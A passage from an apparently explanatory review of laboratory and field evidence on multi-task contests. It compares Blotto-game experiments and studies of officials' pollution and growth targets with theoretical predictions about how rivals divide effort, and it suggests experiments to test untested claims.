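Players were more predictable against strangers than against a regular opponent. Stronger players left the number of tokens in a box unchanged 52% of the time when the experimenters changed the pairs every round, but only 18% of the time when the same two people met repeatedly. For weaker players, the figures were 36% and 24%. A regular opponent has more chance than a stranger to spot a pattern and exploit it. Players who met strangers were also more likely to repeat an allocation if it had just won them a box, but players in fixed pairs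 were not.

The experiment fixed each player's total effort, so it could test only how players divided it. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in almost all earlier experiments on single contests with costly effort, people competed more aggressively than in equilibrium. Possible reasons include mistakes, misjudged probabilities and the pleasure of winning. This tendency matters for predictions about total effort, such as the effect of splitting a prize, because players may not start from the equilibrium level.

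*Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* tests what happens when one task is worth more than the others and the side that takes a majority of the total value wins. In equilibrium, players give the large task more than its proportional share on average, and they usually spread their resources over more tasks than they need to win. In the laboratory, players often spread their resources widely, and they gave the large task more than its proportional share in the treatment where the tasks were most unequal. This supports the idea that a decisive task attracts extra effort, although all the effort came from a fixed budget.

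### Which predictions have faced unequal task costs?

The strongest laboratory evidence is about budgets and prizes. The officials in the field studies probably find some tasks easier than others, but the researchers did not measure how hard each task was for them.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Did the researchers set or measure a different cost for each task? |
|---|---|---|
| Under the share rule, rivals with fixed budgets split them evenly over equal tasks | Chowdhury and colleagues: about two choices in five match exactly | No |
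| Under exact ranking, the weaker side skips some tasks at random | Chowdhury and colleagues: weaker players often did | No |
| Under majority rule, a decisive task attracts more than its proportional share | *Majoritarian Blotto contests*: yes, where tasks were most unequal | No |
| A lower cost on a task leads to better results there | Fang and colleagues: less pollution under experienced leaders | No, they used experience as a proxy |
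| Effort moves away from a task when its return falls | Cao and colleagues: air worsened after cities met their targets | No |
| Total effort on a single old task cannot rise when a new one has its own prize, under the share rule | Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues: growth fell, but effort was not visible and the reward was shared | No |

These studies do not test several of the predictions that depend most on task-specific costs. They do not show whether two rivals spend equal amounts on a task when effort costs one of them less, or whether a favourite reduces effort on a low-cost task that nobody else contests. They also do not test whether adding an activity under a shared prize raises effort on the existing ones when it makes the contest more even.

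Some of the newest theory also hasn't been tested this way. Fan and colleagues (2026) and Kuang and Lu (2026) let costs differ between competitors but not between tasks. Kuang and Lu prove that a competitor should always divide its total effort equally among identical tasks, however it randomises that total. For some levels of luck, the higher-cost competitor should take part with a probability equal to its rival's unit cost divided by its own. If its cost is twice as high, it should stay out of all the tasks half the time. Under exact ranking with fixed budgets, the weaker side instead skips some tasks but not others, so an experiment could tell the two patterns apart.

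An experiment could test Zhang's claim with the earlier example of opposite strengths by adding the second task and measuring effort on the first. Under the share rule, that effort should stay the same if the caps on total effort don't bind and fall if they do. If Zhang is right, it should rise.

To test the case of a shared prize with efforts that multiply, an experimenter would need to start with a very uneven contest. In the earlier example, where the favourite began with a 67% chance of winning, the largest possible rise in effort on the old activity was so small that the usual variation in players' choices could hide it.
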